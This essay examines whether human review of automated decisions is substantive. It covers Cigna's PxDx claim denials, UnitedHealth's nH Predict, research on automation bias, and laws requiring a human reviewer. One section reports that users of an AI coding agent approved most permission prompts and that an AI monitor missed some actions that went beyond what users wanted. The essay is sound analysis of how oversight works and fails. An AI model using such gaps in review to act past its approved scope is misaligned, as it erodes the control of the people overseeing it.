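In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published internal figures from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim.

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of tests and treatments and the conditions for which Cigna will pay for them. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a doctor signs the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they signed without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. PxDx is a simple matching tool more than a decade old, so the case is about automation in general rather than modern AI.

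An ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. With PxDx, a denial needed only a quick signature. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a careful review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, more than the saving. Cigna had been paying these claims without any review, and the quick signature made it profitable to deny them.

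Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients in California, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of valid claims. Cigna also told InsuranceNewsNet, in *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment.

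Cigna has a point about speed, since a doctor may need only a moment to confirm that the codes don't match when the policy plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis. But a clerk could do that equally well. The letters sent to patients, signed by a doctor, called their tests medically unnecessary, which is a judgment about the patient.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because they could not point to anything in their health plans that required Cigna to pay or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed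 that Cigna respond to the patients' request for a class action by 11 January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate now leads a lawsuit against the company. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the software at the centre of the case, nH Predict, made by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. The software compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

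Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says naviHealth's documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the target applied to each employee's average, an employee could still extend one patient's stay by shortening another's.

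UnitedHealth says in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that doctors, not AI, decided to end coverage. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers deny an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims at all, and that patients may struggle to prove otherwise.

The 90 percent error rate that many reports attribute to nH Predict comes from a lawsuit, which bases the figure only on denials that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be very low or very high.

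The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation's much-quoted finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals, where a naviHealth witness says the company doesn't use nH Predict, so the software may not explain the whole increase. The higher denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

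The court has dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors, how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who used it, and what UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board said about it. The patients must ask for a class action by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

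In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients propose an unusual way to measure some of their losses, which is to calculate how much they overpaid for their insurance because of the company's alleged misconduct. If the court accepts this, UnitedHealth could owe members money for providing only nominal review instead of the human decision-makers it promised, without anyone having to establish that each denial was medically wrong.

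UnitedHealth says it would pay any judgment through self-insurance, so an outside insurer would not charge it more. AI exclusions and premium discounts have no effect on a company that self-insures.

In both cases, the surviving claims rely heavily on what the insurer told its members about human decision-makers. A company can limit this kind of liability by making reviewers more careful or, where the law doesn't require people to decide, by no longer promising that they will.

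### Approval prompts in coding tools

Software developers now routinely review AI decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of these requests. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

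Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action beforehand to watching more closely and intervening occasionally. This may work better for coding, where a developer can often undo a mistake, than for bank transfers.

Users who approved 93 percent of requests weren't necessarily careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic worried that people stop reading when they see too many prompts, and introduced a mode in which another AI model decides which actions to block. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the model missed 17 percent, or about nine. Anthropic published no comparable figure for human reviewers, so it isn't clear whether the model or a person is the better check.

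### Why people miss the errors of reliable systems

If a system makes one error in every 1,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 300 decisions a day, she will come across an error about every three days. If she approves everything unread, she will still be right 99.9 percent of the time, and she may never learn about the mistakes she let through. Under these conditions people tend to show automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of this bias as using the system's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

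Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced got 46 percent right and the least experienced got 20 percent.

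Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to disagree with the AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI. In these procedures, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the two periods may explain part of the fall.

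Adding a person can make decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. If this pattern holds in real workplaces, reviewers will prevent fewer errors as AI improves, and a company will have less reason to pay for review even if it bears the full cost of its mistakes.

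### Reviewers who catch errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score for each report. A technical fault caused it to show some incorrect scores, which created an accidental test of the workers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the workers' decisions with the scores the software should have shown.

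The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they did not depend on the score. They did not catch every error, and the study doesn't show whether their decisions made children safer. But the study is good evidence that their review was substantive, because it comes from ordinary work and the workers did not know they were being tested.

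Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. The Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

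The second reviewer made the wrong decision even after looking at the records. The third reviewer did not work for Cigna, which may have made it easier to disagree. One case is not enough to tell which difference mattered, but it shows that a human reviewer could find the error.

Potter reports that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so a second review changed the result in roughly 300,000 cases. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and doctors often send new documents, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first reviewer was careless.

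Companies can also direct reviewers to the cases where they are most useful. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a short list of answers, which contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the list has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This improved accuracy on some tasks. In Sweden's breast-screening trial, a second radiologist likewise read only the riskiest mammograms.

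Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes software could show the reviewing doctor the likely result of each treatment instead of recommending one. The doctor would then have to combine those predictions with what the patient had told her. Lawton and colleagues report no trial of this design.

Review may have been better in Allegheny than at Cigna because it took less extra work. The county's workers had to take the calls anyway, so gathering independent evidence added little to their job. A Cigna doctor would have had to open a file solely to check the software. Reviewers are more likely to keep checking carefully when they already need the relevant information for the rest of their work.

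### Laws that require a person

Many governments require human involvement in automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and raised two objections. First, most assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, despite considerable evidence that they often can't. Second, the presence of a person makes a flawed system seem acceptable and lets the officials who chose it pass responsibility to the staff who operate it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that human oversight works before they rely on it.

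PxDx fits Green's second objection well. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If ProPublica's account is right, that rule led Cigna to attach a doctor's signature to its automated denials but did not stop them. The Allegheny case is evidence against the view that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports Green's remedy, because researchers could measure whether the workers caught errors.

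California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on data about groups of patients. The patients suing Cigna rely on an older part of the same California statute, which they say already required doctors to make these decisions. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and does not require insurers to measure how many errors their doctors catch. It also has little effect on nH Predict, because federal law overrides most state regulation of private Medicare plans. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring an insurer's medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

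The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act covers the reviewer's knowledge and authority more fully than SB 1120, but neither law sets a minimum review time or a required rate of catching errors.

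Courts can still treat a decision as automated when a person only nominally reviews it. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to give companies a reason to add a human reviewer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee who simply follows the score does not exempt it from the restriction. The ruling makes nominal review less useful as protection against liability in Europe, at least for decisions about individuals.

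### Which job the reviewer has, and who should pay

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what role that person should play. The role may be to correct errors, take over in an emergency, explain a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, or slow the process down. It may also be to accept responsibility or to preserve a job that software could do.

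Human review can serve different purposes, such as correcting errors, treating people with dignity and accepting responsibility, and each requires different conditions. An employee who phones a rejected applicant to explain the decision can treat the applicant with dignity without having the power to change the outcome. A reviewer who must correct errors needs that power, along with evidence and time. At 1.2 seconds per claim, Cigna's doctors could have accepted responsibility, but they could hardly have served the other purposes. If a law named error correction as the purpose of review, a patient could more easily show that such a review was inadequate.

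In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), Charlotte Tschider proposes moving liability from the person who reviews or uses an AI system's output to the organisations whose employees select its data, train it, test it and decide when it is ready to sell. Contracts and the difficulty of proving a defect often protect these organisations from paying for the harm.

A rule along Tschider's lines would matter most where a hospital buys its software from another company. It would change less at UnitedHealth, where the company that owns nH Predict also employs the reviewers. If the rule went too far, it could also weaken review. A developer can't decide how many minutes a hospital gives its doctors per case, and a hospital that owed nothing for missed errors would have less reason to give them enough. The managers who set time limits and targets are outside the loop too, so the rule would need to keep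 their employer liable.

### A test of substantive review

Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An insurer, court or regulator could apply both ideas by asking six questions.

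1. How long does the reviewer spend on each case, compared with the time a competent person needs to decide it without the system?
2. Can she see evidence that the system did not produce, preferably before she sees its answer?
3. Can she refuse without being punished or missing a target?
4. How often does she override the system when it is wrong, and how often when it is right?
5. What share of known errors does she catch, including any planted to test her?
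6. Who pays if she approves a harmful decision?

The fourth question asks for two rates because one alone can mislead. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and two reviewers each override 20 of those decisions. Both have an override rate of 2 percent, but if the first corrects 15 errors and the second corrects none, only the first is useful.

The fifth question should carry the most weight, because whether a review is substantive depends on how reliably it catches errors, however long it takes. The first three help explain a poor result and show whether the employer has given the reviewer a realistic task. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a responsibility should be achievable with the abilities and support a person has. Their example of one that isn't is having to take over a self-driving car instantly. The last question shows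 whether anyone has a financial reason to improve the review.

| Question | Cigna's PxDx | Allegheny's hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Long enough to hear the report and look up records |
| Independent evidence | No patient file, according to former doctors; codes, policy and basic claim details, according to Cigna | The caller's account and the family's records |
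| Authority to refuse | Doctors could decline to sign, but monthly scorecards showed how fast they cleared cases | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval |
| Override rate | Not public | Higher when the score was wrong |
| Errors caught | Not public for the first review | Some, as the recalculated scores show |
| Who pays for a wrong approval | Often the patient, since Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal | A child left in danger or a family investigated without cause |

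On the reported facts, the first review at Cigna was nominal. If Cigna's account is correct, its doctors had more information than their former colleagues describe, but the company would still need to show that they sometimes refused to sign and were right to. Cigna has given the plaintiffs nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may include the override rate.

Allegheny County's human review meets the criteria for evidence and errors caught, with some doubt about authority. US law rarely lets a child sue a county for failing to investigate, so liability can't explain why those workers were careful. They had information of their own, and deciding which reports to investigate was still their job.
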